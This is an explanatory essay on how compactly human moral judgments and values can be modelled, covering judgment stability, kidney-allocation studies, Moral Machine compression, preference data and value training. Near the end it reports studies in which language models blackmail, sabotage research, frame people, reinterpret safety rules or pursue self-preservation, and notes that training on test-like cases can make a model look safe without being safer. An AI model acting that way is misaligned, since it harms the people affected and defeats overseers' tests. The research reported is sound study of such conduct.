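$$v = x_1 + \left(1-\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\right)x_2 + \left(1-\tfrac{3\sigma}{4}\right)x_3 + \left(1-\tfrac{7\sigma}{8}\right)x_4$$

which is a weighted sum with different weights for different people. The weighted-sum model that it beat used the same fixed weights (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6) for everyone. The discovery improved the predictions and found a short formula, but the formula fits more than one story about what people are doing. Compact moral models have the same ambiguity, for example when a product of benefits and a sum with a penalty for inequality favour the same proposals.

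Fewer than a hundred people had taken part in the product study, so without Centaur the researchers would have needed to collect a huge data set. Centaur would be very useful for moral vignettes too, which also tend to come in small numbers. But researchers who use this method treat every difference between the reference model and the compact model as a possible discovery. If the reference were one of the models that rated the whistleblower, the largest differences could lead them to add a term for the desire to help others, even though people's ratings of that desire didn't change when the physician spoke up. A new experiment with people would expose that mistake if it measured motives as well as verdicts.

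## How much of the unexplained part is disagreement and inconsistency?

Comparing a compact model with a better predictor reveals only the errors that some model can avoid. Many other errors arise because two people judge the same case differently, or because one person judges it differently a week later. Giving a model each respondent's identity helps it predict lasting disagreements between people, but not random changes in one person's answers.

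### Separating the parts with repeated questions

The part of the data that a simple model misses can include patterns that everyone's answers share, stable differences between people, and inconsistency in each person's own answers. Researchers can estimate the size of each if many people judge the same set of cases twice.

They need two correlations, both calculated over all people and cases. When two different people judge a case, their answers have only the case in common, so the correlation between them is the share of the variance that comes from the case. When one person judges it twice, the answers also share that person's general severity and personal view of the case. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes a similar division for judgments of faces. In an invented moral survey, the calculation could look like this:

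| Part of the variance in single answers | How to estimate it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the compact model | The model's explained variance | 30% |
| Shared structure the model lacks | Correlation between two people (0.40) minus the model's 0.30 | 10% |
| Stable differences between people | Correlation of one person with themselves (0.80) minus 0.40 | 40% |
| Inconsistency | 1 minus 0.80 | 20% |

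If everyone had answered only once, the last two rows would be a single row of 60%. Averaging answers over a very large group removes the variance in both rows, leaving 40% of the original variance. The same model would therefore explain 30/40, or 75%, of the variance in the averages.

The estimate of inconsistency can be too low if people remember their first answer and repeat it, or too high if they change their minds for a good reason.

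### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), and rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

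For each dilemma, they correlated the two sets of ratings across participants. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and averaged 0.66. Because each correlation covers a single dilemma, it measures how much of the disagreement about that dilemma is stable. In the invented survey, the correlation would be 40/60, or 0.67. So about two thirds of the disagreement about these dilemmas came from lasting differences between people, and one third from inconsistency.

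Participants changed 49% of their ratings, often only slightly. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, for example from "should" to "should not", and these reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

In a third round another week later, judgments correlated at 0.74 with those from the second round, and 12% reversed. Participants may have settled into their views, but only 241 remained in the analysis, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

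Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as responses to two questionnaires about moral values, on three measures of stability. For one of these questionnaires, which measures the five moral foundations, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 from one study and 0.46 to 0.75 from another. These correlations are between total scores, which average out some of the noise in individual questions, so answers to single questions are probably less stable.

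The stability of a view also depends on the topic and on how much the person bases it on morality. In five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes changed less when they said those attitudes were based on morality. Judgments about hypothetical trolley problems may therefore be less stable than people's views on issues they care about.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

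Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated questions more often. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, answering 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice per session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features randomized.

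One of these pairs was a close call. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Across all answers, 52.9% favoured patient A, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't be right more than 53% of the time. But on average, individuals gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for all six pairs, based on 52 participants:

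| Pair | Best accuracy with one prediction for everyone | Best accuracy with one prediction per person | Left over as inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call described above | 53% | 86% | 14% |
| Second controversial pair | 63% | 86% | 14% |
| Third controversial pair | 72% | 88% | 12% |
| Three uncontroversial pairs | Over 99% | At least 99% | At most 1% |

For the controversial pairs, most, or at least half, of the unavoidable errors in making the same prediction for everyone come from stable disagreement. The personal figures are slightly too high, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same answers they then counted. For example, someone who decided twenty answers by coin toss would appear 59% consistent on average.

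With an inconsistency of 14%, two answers by the same person differ more than 14% of the time, since either could be the unusual one. Given how much consistency varied between participants, the two answers would differ about 20% of the time for the close call.

Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that people gave inconsistent answers because they rushed. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. They were also less consistent when the two patients had similar scores, calculated as a weighted sum of features fitted to all of each participant's answers. The correlation between consistency and the difference in scores was 0.43. A compact model that turns differences in value into probabilities predicts this pattern, so it can often indicate which answers will be inconsistent even though it can't predict the answers.

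The researchers also fitted separate models to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions chose the same patient in about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. The real difference between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others is probably larger than six points, because the models of the same person used only one session each and so contained more estimation error than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. This error lowers the measured agreement, and even an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88–89% between sessions.

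### Noise or a change of mind?

If people change their answers because they have found better reasons, the changes should last. In the study of dilemmas, the odds that a participant would change a rating in the third week were about three times as high if they had changed it in the second. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they made about 17% of the changes between the first two weeks. Most changes therefore look more like wavering than considered revisions.

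In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight features. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when more features conflicted.

The researchers then divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. Models trained on the least stable group's answers made more errors than those trained on the most stable group's. With one type of personal model, the difference was 16 percentage points. Much of this is unavoidable, because no fixed model can accurately predict someone who gives different answers to the same question. But for the least stable group, errors also increased with the number of questions since training, clearly in three of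 four tests. If these people's answers had varied only randomly, a model would have been equally inaccurate at every later point, so some of their priorities must have drifted.

Participants with stable answers changed in another way, relying on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone don't distinguish the two. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney decisions, gives examples of people working out what mattered to them. When asked for their reasons, two participants changed their opinion about whether a patient's dependants mattered.

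A person's answers to several moral questions can fluctuate together. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) gave students a version of the moral foundations questionnaire six times within about 25 minutes. Differences between students were larger than the changes within them. A model with two sources of fluctuation, one for harm and fairness and another for loyalty, authority and purity, fitted the changes better than a model with a single source. If a person's answers to related questions fluctuate together, averaging over more questions in the same session removes less noise than it would if the answers varied independently.

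### Giving each person their own weights

A model with separate weights for each person can predict stable disagreement, but it needs enough answers to estimate those weights. A Moral Machine session contains only thirteen dilemmas, so Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used other visitors' answers to help estimate each visitor's weights.

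They first reduced the survey's characters and circumstances to 18 features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". Each visitor $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$ on these features, and the model assumes that the lists within a group vary around the group's average $w^g$:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much people in the group differ on each weight and which weights tend to vary together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a visitor's choice about an infant helps predict a later choice about a pregnant woman.

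For example, suppose the group's average weight on youth is 0.6, and a visitor's few answers alone give an estimate of 1.6. If true weights have a variance of 0.25 between people and the visitor's estimate has an error variance of 0.75, the model gives that estimate a share of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, and the group average the rest. The combined estimate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.85. As the visitor answers more dilemmas, the error variance falls and the combined estimate moves towards the one based on that visitor's answers alone.

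Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight answers per visitor and predicted the remaining five. Its accuracy improved as they increased the number of visitors from 4 to 128. A model that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve, because it doesn't use other people's answers. Their model also did better than a version with shared weights, which they attribute to individual differences. They describe the groups as countries or cultures, but the prediction test treated all visitors as one group, so it doesn't measure how much knowing someone's country would help.

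Kidney studies provide many more answers per person. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate model to each person's answers from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, then tested it on new answers from the same person. An ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% of choices in the first study and 89% in the second. Random forests, which can represent complicated interactions between features, predicted only 86% and 85%, probably because they need more data.

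For comparison, the weighted sums that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to different participants predicted the same choice of patient in 78–80% of pairs. Using another participant's weights would therefore lower accuracy by roughly ten percentage points or more. Average weights would probably predict better than a randomly chosen participant's, so the advantage of personal weights over shared ones is likely to be somewhat smaller. Keswani and colleagues compared personal models with a shared one, a small language model trained on everyone's answers, and the shared model made more errors in every group. But it also used a different method, which could explain part of the difference.

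### Thresholds and weights that depend on other features

Personal weights don't necessarily describe how a person decides. Some people care mainly about whether a patient has any dependants, so the step from none to one matters a lot and the step from one to two hardly matters. A weighted sum has to treat both steps alike. Other people count how many features favour each patient, or decide based on a single feature.

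Cousins and colleagues allow for such strategies by replacing each weight with a curve. The probability of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 is

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\sum_j h_j(x_{1j}) - \sum_j h_j(x_{2j})\right)$$

where $x_{1j}$ is patient 1's value on feature $j$, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Each curve $h_j$ can be a straight line, level off or jump at a threshold, provided that it never changes direction. A curve can also depend on another feature of the same patient. For one participant, the fitted model gave weight to years of life gained only when the patient had no dependants.

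For that participant, the curves predicted 78% of new choices and a weighted sum 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between test splits. Across all participants, the curves improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point. They helped more with simulated decision-makers built to use thresholds and similar rules (89% compared with 85%).

A weighted sum can predict nearly as well as the correct rule. In one simulation, the decision-maker gave a patient one point for having any dependants and another for waiting more than six years. The weighted sum's accuracy was within two percentage points of the more faithful model's. Good predictions from linear weights are therefore weak evidence that people weigh things linearly. The differences would matter more for unusual patients, such as one with eight dependants, because a weighted sum would keep adding value for each dependant.

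### Wording and order

Repeating a question doesn't reveal every arbitrary influence on the answer. If all participants read the same wording and it pushes them in the same direction, its effect looks like a property of the case. The effect then raises the noise ceiling, even though a model that uses only the morally relevant facts can't predict it.

The best-known example is a choice between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 people. 72% of people prefer one option to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors when it is described as saving 200 people, but only 22% do when it is described as 400 people dying. If half of a sample read each version, the wording would explain about 25% of the variance in their answers.

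Most framing effects are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. In studies that showed each version to different people, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or about 6% of the variance. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1% of the variance.

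An average difference between groups doesn't show how many people the wording affects. A gap of ten percentage points could mean that 10% of people would switch, or that 30% would switch one way and 20% the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* for showing both wordings to the same people, as they did for four types of framing effect.

The order of the cases can also change people's judgments. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that order affects only judgments of acts people normally accept, and only when those acts come right after one that people reject. For example, someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge may be less willing to accept throwing the switch. The paper's experiment largely confirmed this. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025), the effect disappeared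 or worked in both directions when the dilemmas involved objects instead of people.

A model that scores each case separately can't represent order effects, where the order of the cases changes people's judgments. Whether these effects count as noise depends on the study's design. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed each participant the dilemmas in the same order every week, so order effects would have made their answers look more stable. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the questions and the layout, so their estimate of inconsistency includes any effects of presentation.

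### Differences between countries

Cultural differences can be obvious in averages and still explain little of the variation in individual answers. Suppose 55% of people approve of an act in half of all countries and 45% approve in the other half, with equally many respondents from each half. Which half a person comes from then explains only 1% of the variance in answers.

In the six-country study of physical harm, differences in how harshly participants generally judged explained more than twice as much of the variance as country, group membership and social distance combined. People in the same country evidently differed a lot in how severely they judged.

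Some differences between samples are much larger. *Just wrong?* studied responses to the Heinz dilemma, a story about stealing a medicine to save a life, in non-Western samples. The share of participants who initially answered "wrong" was 21% in one sample, 58% in another and 72% in a third. The first sample had only 42 people, and differences in recruitment or procedure could explain part of the range. But a model with weights from the first sample would predict the wrong majority in the other two.

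### Which data sets are close to their ceiling?

For a few data sets, the published figures allow at least a rough estimate of how much a better model could add:

| Data | Best compact model | Noise ceiling | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, one prediction for everyone | 76–77% of answers | Between 77% and 80% | Little |
| Kidney choices, personal weights | About 90% of answers | Roughly 93–96% | Little |
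| War scenarios, average share of soldiers saved | About 98% of variance | Close to 100% | Little |
| Queue videos, average per map | 79% of variance | Probably above 90% | Some |
| Reddit posts, by type of dilemma | At most 7–8% of variance | At least 35% | A lot |
| Fishing hooks and the neighbour's house | Differs by study | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wrongness of single acts, from ratings of harm and injustice | 30–79% of variance | Unknown | Unknown |

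The ceiling for kidney choices comes from how consistently participants answered the six repeated pairs. Three of these were meant to be easy and three difficult, so the ceiling for randomly generated pairs could be somewhat higher or lower. If the estimated ceiling is right, personal weights capture between 87% and 93% of the possible improvement over guessing.

For the queue videos, the most a model could explain depends on how closely participants agreed, which the researchers don't report. Even if two participants' ratings correlated at only 0.2, the average ratings of 49 people would have a reliability of 92%. The model therefore probably misses some patterns that participants' judgments share.

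The Reddit figure is a minimum. The average verdict of three or four other participants correlated at 0.59 with the forum's, and so explained 35% of the variance in how strongly the forum condemned each post. These participants had only the post to judge from, so at least that much of the variance must be predictable from it. The true share is probably higher, because an average of so few verdicts is noisy. The type of dilemma explains less than a quarter of that 35%.

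The Moral Machine's ceiling applies only to models that make the same prediction for everyone. Nobody seems to have measured how consistent its visitors are. If they are about as consistent as the kidney participants, a model with accurate weights for each person could score well above 77%.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, many participants gave the same answer to every version of the fishing hook question. They may hold firm views, or they may have repeated their first answer to save effort. Asking them about a single version a week later would help distinguish these explanations.

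## How compressible are human values for AI training?

Developers who want an AI system to respect human values have to convey those values through examples, written principles or a formula that scores its behaviour. A short description of those values would be easier to write and to check for mistakes. Twenty-two numbers predict Moral Machine answers almost as well as a neural network does, which suggests that at least some human values can be stated briefly.

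To measure how briefly, imagine a sender who wants to transmit people's answers to a receiver who already has the questions. The sender first transmits a model, then uses its predictions to encode the answers in fewer bits. The length of the whole message is

$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{answers given the model})$$

The answers are *compressible* to the extent that a model can shorten this total. Adding detail to the model helps only if it saves more bits in the answers than the detail takes to transmit.

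### The Moral Machine in bits

Agrawal and colleagues reported a "normalized" AIC for each of their models but didn't define the term. It is probably the AIC divided by the number of answers. If so, the parameter penalty is nearly zero with millions of answers, and dividing the normalized AIC by 2 ln 2 (about 1.386) gives the bits per answer.

The accuracy scores support this reading. The hybrid model is right 75.6% of the time. A model with that accuracy needs 0.80 bits per answer if it is always equally confident, and a little less if it is rightly more confident about some dilemmas than others. The hybrid model's AIC of 1.052 converts to 0.76 bits.

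The table shows the conversion for all the models. The last column is the length of a message containing all 15.2 million answers, including 32 bits for each of the model's parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Normalized AIC | Bits per answer | Share of the network's saving | Whole message, million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0% | 15.2 |
| Two rules | 2 | 1.303 | 0.94 | 22% | 14.3 |
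| Weighted lives | 20 | 1.161 | 0.84 | 58% | 12.8 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 1.052 | 0.76 | 86% | 11.6 |
| Hybrid plus six contrasts | 28 | 1.021 | 0.74 | 94% | 11.2 |
| Final interpretable model | 211 | 0.999 | 0.72 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Neural network | About 3,500 | 0.999 | 0.72 | 100% | 11.1 |

The hybrid model's 22 numbers take up about 700 bits and shorten the message by 3.7 million bits. This is 86% of the network's saving, lower than the hybrid model's 96% completeness measured by accuracy, because a model also loses bits when it picks the right side with the wrong confidence.

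Even the best model only shortens the message to 72% of its original length. Most of the information in the answers is about who happened to answer and what they clicked that day, which the facts of the dilemma can't predict. The answers as a whole therefore compress rather poorly, but very few numbers are enough to describe the part that is predictable from the dilemma.

The best model also depends on how many answers there are to transmit. The network saves about 0.04 bits per answer compared with the hybrid model but takes about 112,000 more bits to describe. It would take roughly 3 million answers to offset the longer description, and more if a smaller data set made the network less accurate.

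### What does the receiver already know?

The receiver gets each dilemma as a list of characters and signals, so the message doesn't need to include definitions of a doctor, a child or a red light. A receiver with only a video of the street would need a much longer message.

People who call human values simple may therefore mean quite different things:

- A few weights are enough once someone has supplied the relevant features.
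- A few written principles are enough for a reader who already has human concepts.
- A few dimensions are enough to predict which of two answers from a chatbot people will prefer.

The Moral Machine supports only the claim about weights. "Don't betray a friend's trust" is a short principle to a person, but weights on pedestrians can't express it, and a program without the concept of friendship can't apply it. Preferences between chatbot answers could depend on a few dimensions because people care about few things, or because the answers they compared differed in few ways.

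### Complex values or short pointers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that human values have many parts and that leaving out one of them could ruin the future. In one of his examples, a powerful system that shares all our values except our dislike of repetition might fill the future with one excellent experience, replayed forever.

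This argument makes two separate claims. Values are *complex* if their shortest description is long, and *fragile* if a small error in the description leads to a terrible outcome. A 22-number formula would be simple but fragile if one wrong sign led to a terrible outcome. A long list of preferences about furniture would be complex, but most mistakes in it would do little harm.

The opposing argument is that the description can be short if the system already has a good model of the world. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of boredom, cruelty and fairness, so a developer doesn't have to define them. If the model could distinguish a million candidate concepts, 20 bits would be enough to pick out one. In the notation above, $L(\text{values})$ may be very large while $L(\text{values given the world model})$ is small.

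There is good evidence that language models have many of these concepts. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which models generalised from principles as broad as "do what's best for humanity". It also cites findings that models trained on human feedback agree well with human preferences without being given any principles. Those models need no extra description of the preferences, but only because their earlier training already conveyed them.

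A short pointer can still select the wrong concept, because "what people value", "what people say they value" and "what earns approval from a rater" give the same answer in most situations. A system can also predict accurately what people value without pursuing it, so good predictions alone don't resolve Yudkowsky's concern.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that the same examples can fit different values. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents about the values it was supposed to have. The first copy's documents explained its cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second's by a preference for American things. Both copies then received identical examples of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second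 took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The written explanations determined which value each copy learned from the examples.

### How a small average error can hide a grave one

Whether a compact model's mistakes matter depends on which cases it gets wrong. In the earlier Moral Machine analysis by Agrawal and colleagues, the model with weights and two rules correctly predicted 76.3% of answers but often mispredicted choices between people and pets. For example, 82.6% of visitors chose to save a baby in a stroller over a cat when the baby was crossing illegally, but the model predicted 42.5%.

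This mistake adds about 0.49 bits of loss per answer to that dilemma. If one answer in a thousand concerned such a case, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005 bits. Neither accuracy nor likelihood measures how bad it would be to act on the mistake.

Using a model to choose actions makes its rare errors matter more. Suppose it badly overrates one option in 10,000. Someone choosing among ten options would encounter an overrated one about once in a thousand decisions. A system that uses the same model to search 100,000 options will almost certainly find at least one, and will then choose it because the error makes it score highest.

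An AI system may also face cases outside the range of the data. In one of the models that Agrawal and colleagues fitted, a girl has a weight of 1.29 and a dog has a weight of 0.152. If we simply add the weights, nine dogs outweigh the girl. Almost nobody would accept that answer, but the weights could still predict every dilemma in the survey well, because the survey never put more than five characters on one side.

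### Compressing preferences into principles

Companies train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same request. They often use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers. Most choices concern helpfulness and style, so they aren't moral judgment data in the sense used earlier. But some involve dangerous requests or political questions, and they directly affect how chatbots behave.

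In *constitutional AI*, a language model gives feedback by consulting a list of written principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues reverse this process, starting with people's choices and looking for the principles that best reproduce them. If $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that language model $M$ makes after reading constitution $c$, the aim is

$$\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with at most } n \text{ principles}$$

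Their program asks a language model to suggest reasons for each choice and groups similar suggestions together. It then tests how often one suggestion from each group favours the answer people chose, and keeps the best ones.

In one test, the program wrote constitutions from 65 choices, and the researchers checked them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well with and without a constitution. Its agreement was slightly lower with one, perhaps because it focused on a few principles instead of using its usual, more nuanced judgment.

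The researchers then reversed all the choices, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed data 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one, so a few written principles can convey a lot. But reversing the choices GPT-4o made without a constitution would give about 73% agreement. For a model that can already predict people's preferences, the instruction "choose the opposite" is therefore both shorter and more accurate than the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed data with the same constitutions, so how long a description needs to be also depends on how well the model can follow it.

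Several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and a principle can fit the choices even if nobody used it to make them. The program also finds patterns that few people would defend as values. For example, in data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices it applied to.

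### How many dimensions do preferences have?

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that distinguish the two answers in each pair. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the difference between two embeddings as a short list of active features. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for each pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".

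Across seven data sets, these features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with three billion parameters. They achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable signal in six data sets.

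The features came closer to a predictor that used the full embeddings, with 84% of its improvement. So roughly two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model arises before the compression, because the embeddings lack information that the reward model can use. Using more features improved the predictions only slightly.

The small number of features may also reflect the chatbot answers more than the people choosing between them. Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable* preferences, the ways the paired answers differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. If both answers always express the same view on religion, the data can't show what people think of it.

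In two of the data sets, participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 language models, and the features mostly concerned style and whether the chatbot engaged with the question. In the other, a single model wrote four answers intended to reflect different values, and the features mostly concerned content, such as environmental issues or social justice.

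A short description of one data set can also be wrong about another. In data that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless, people chose answers that went along with violent or illegal requests 14 percentage points less often. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people chose answers that refused a request 31 points less often, and the answer they preferred was often toxic. Averaging the two data sets would hide this conflict. Because the features were readable, Movva and colleagues could find the cases where people had chosen against a refusal and relabel the harmful ones. This improved safety by 37% on a standard test without lowering overall performance.

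*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) uses a reward model made of 20 specialised parts. One handles requests for advice about personal, professional or academic problems. A feature's importance can therefore depend on the kind of request, which isn't possible with a single list of weights.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) represented each answer by the 2,048 numbers that a reward model computes just before its final score. They subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's and looked for the directions in which these differences varied most. The first direction alone predicted 73.5% of the choices in a standard test, slightly more than the 73.3% predicted by a conventionally trained score.

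One dimension wasn't enough for more specific preferences. The conventional score identified the more humorous answer only 69% of the time, while another direction did so 96%of the time. Using 100 directions, with weights fitted to five examples of each preference, raised average accuracy across five such preferences from 71% to 90%. Adding more directions hardly improved accuracy.

Apart from an adjustment for the average difference, the directions describe how the answers vary, whichever ones people prefer, so these results don't show that human preferences have about 100 dimensions. The analysis depends on the products $zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between two answers, which stay the same if the preferred and rejected answers swap places. Information about preferences comes from the reward model that produced the numbers and from the fitted weights. With the same fitting procedure,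 100 random directions reached 85%, so most of the gain came from fitting the weights to each preference.

### Does training on principles work?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of teaching values to Anthropic's language model Claude. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of additional training:

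| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Showing the right action thousands of times helped only a little. Examples that also gave good reasons worked much better, even though the action was the same. The advice data worked best, although it never showed the model itself facing a temptation. Just 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice data had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests.

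The advice also improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit, while training on situations like those in the tests did not. Such training can therefore make a model look safe in the tests without making it much safer elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from these.

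According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, Claude's constitution is about 20,000 words long. A good predictive model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, so the constitution would take up about 120,000 bits. The Moral Machine network takes up about the same amount when each parameter is stored in 32 bits. Neither figure includes the knowledge needed to interpret the text or the network, which for Claude is nearly everything it learned from other text.

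The training material is far longer than the constitution, but it doesn't necessarily contain much more information about values. A language model wrote the advice data from one part of the constitution at a time, so most of the extra text spells out what the constitution and that model already contained. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

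The shortest statement of a set of values may not be the best for teaching them. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. Models trained on either longer version behaved better in new situations than models trained on the bare rules.

The longer versions also made the models less likely to reinterpret their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, the rate fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with more specific rules and 2% with explanations. The explanations may be partly redundant for a reader who understands the rules perfectly, but they make the rules harder to misread.

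These experiments measured particular kinds of misbehaviour, and Li and colleagues wrote their main document specifically to address self-preservation, which their tests also measured.

The uneven results for Claude also count against the idea that its values already have a compact internal form. If a few general dispositions controlled Claude's behaviour, training that changed its behaviour in one kind of situation should usually change it in others.

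### Prompting models to bargain

A short description can also give a model a method of moral reasoning instead of a list of values. Levine and colleagues tested this with their theory that people choose between following rules and imagining agreements. They gave four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file on a shared drive when the collaborator can't be reached.

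In the easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the hard ones, everyone involved would benefit, including the person the rule protects. The models received one of four prompts:

- Give a simple judgment.
- Identify the relevant rules and apply them.
- Simulate a negotiation and find the solution with the greatest mutual benefit.
- Decide whether to use rules or a negotiation, based on how unusual the case is and what is at stake, and then use that method.

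Models scored nearly perfectly on the easy cases with every prompt. On the hard cases, rule-following had low accuracy, while simulated negotiation was almost always right but generated the most text. The prompt that let models choose a method fell in between on both accuracy and length. It helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

The experiment shows that a short prompt can change how a model reasons and how much computation it uses. It provides much weaker evidence that contractualism captures human values, because the researchers used the contractualist ideal to decide which answers were correct. The negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit, which was also the criterion for a correct answer. The cases also alternate between two patterns, so a single sentence ("break the rule if everyone benefits") would reproduce nearly all the correct answers.

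Scores would probably have been lower if measured against human answers. The researchers developed the prompts using cases based on psychological studies like the one about Hank and his neighbour's house, in which about six in ten participants rejected every offer. A model that always broke the rule for mutual benefit would disagree with many of those participants.

### Predicting judgments and choosing values

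That disagreement needn't be a fault in the model. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to find arrangements that the people affected would accept, which can differ from what most survey respondents approve of. A psychologist who wants to predict answers has to include every influence on them, even the order of the questions, but a developer can deliberately leave some out. For example, a model must give executives' lives more weight than homeless people's to predict the Moral Machine data, but developers can leave that preference out of a self-driving car.

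The values we want an AI to have can be shorter to describe than the data on human moral judgments if they leave out some of the patterns in those judgments. For example, a principle that all human lives count equally needs one weight, while the Moral Machine models needed many. This principle poorly predicts the answers that visitors to the Moral Machine website gave, but that alone isn't an argument against it. The desired values could also take longer to describe than the data, since they have to cover situations that no survey has asked about.

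Kanwal and colleagues argue in *Bounded Morality* that AI systems shouldn't imitate human judgments directly, because those judgments reflect people's limited time, information and computation. They would rather build systems whose moral reasoning covers more people and more of the future as the systems' resources grow.

This avoids copying human shortcuts, but the system still needs a goal. Kanwal and colleagues take a measure of welfare as given and don't argue for any particular values. Their measure can have a separate term for each person and for each person's influence on another, which means up to 10,000 terms for 100 people. Unless a simpler rule generates those terms, a short reasoning procedure could still depend on a very long description of values.
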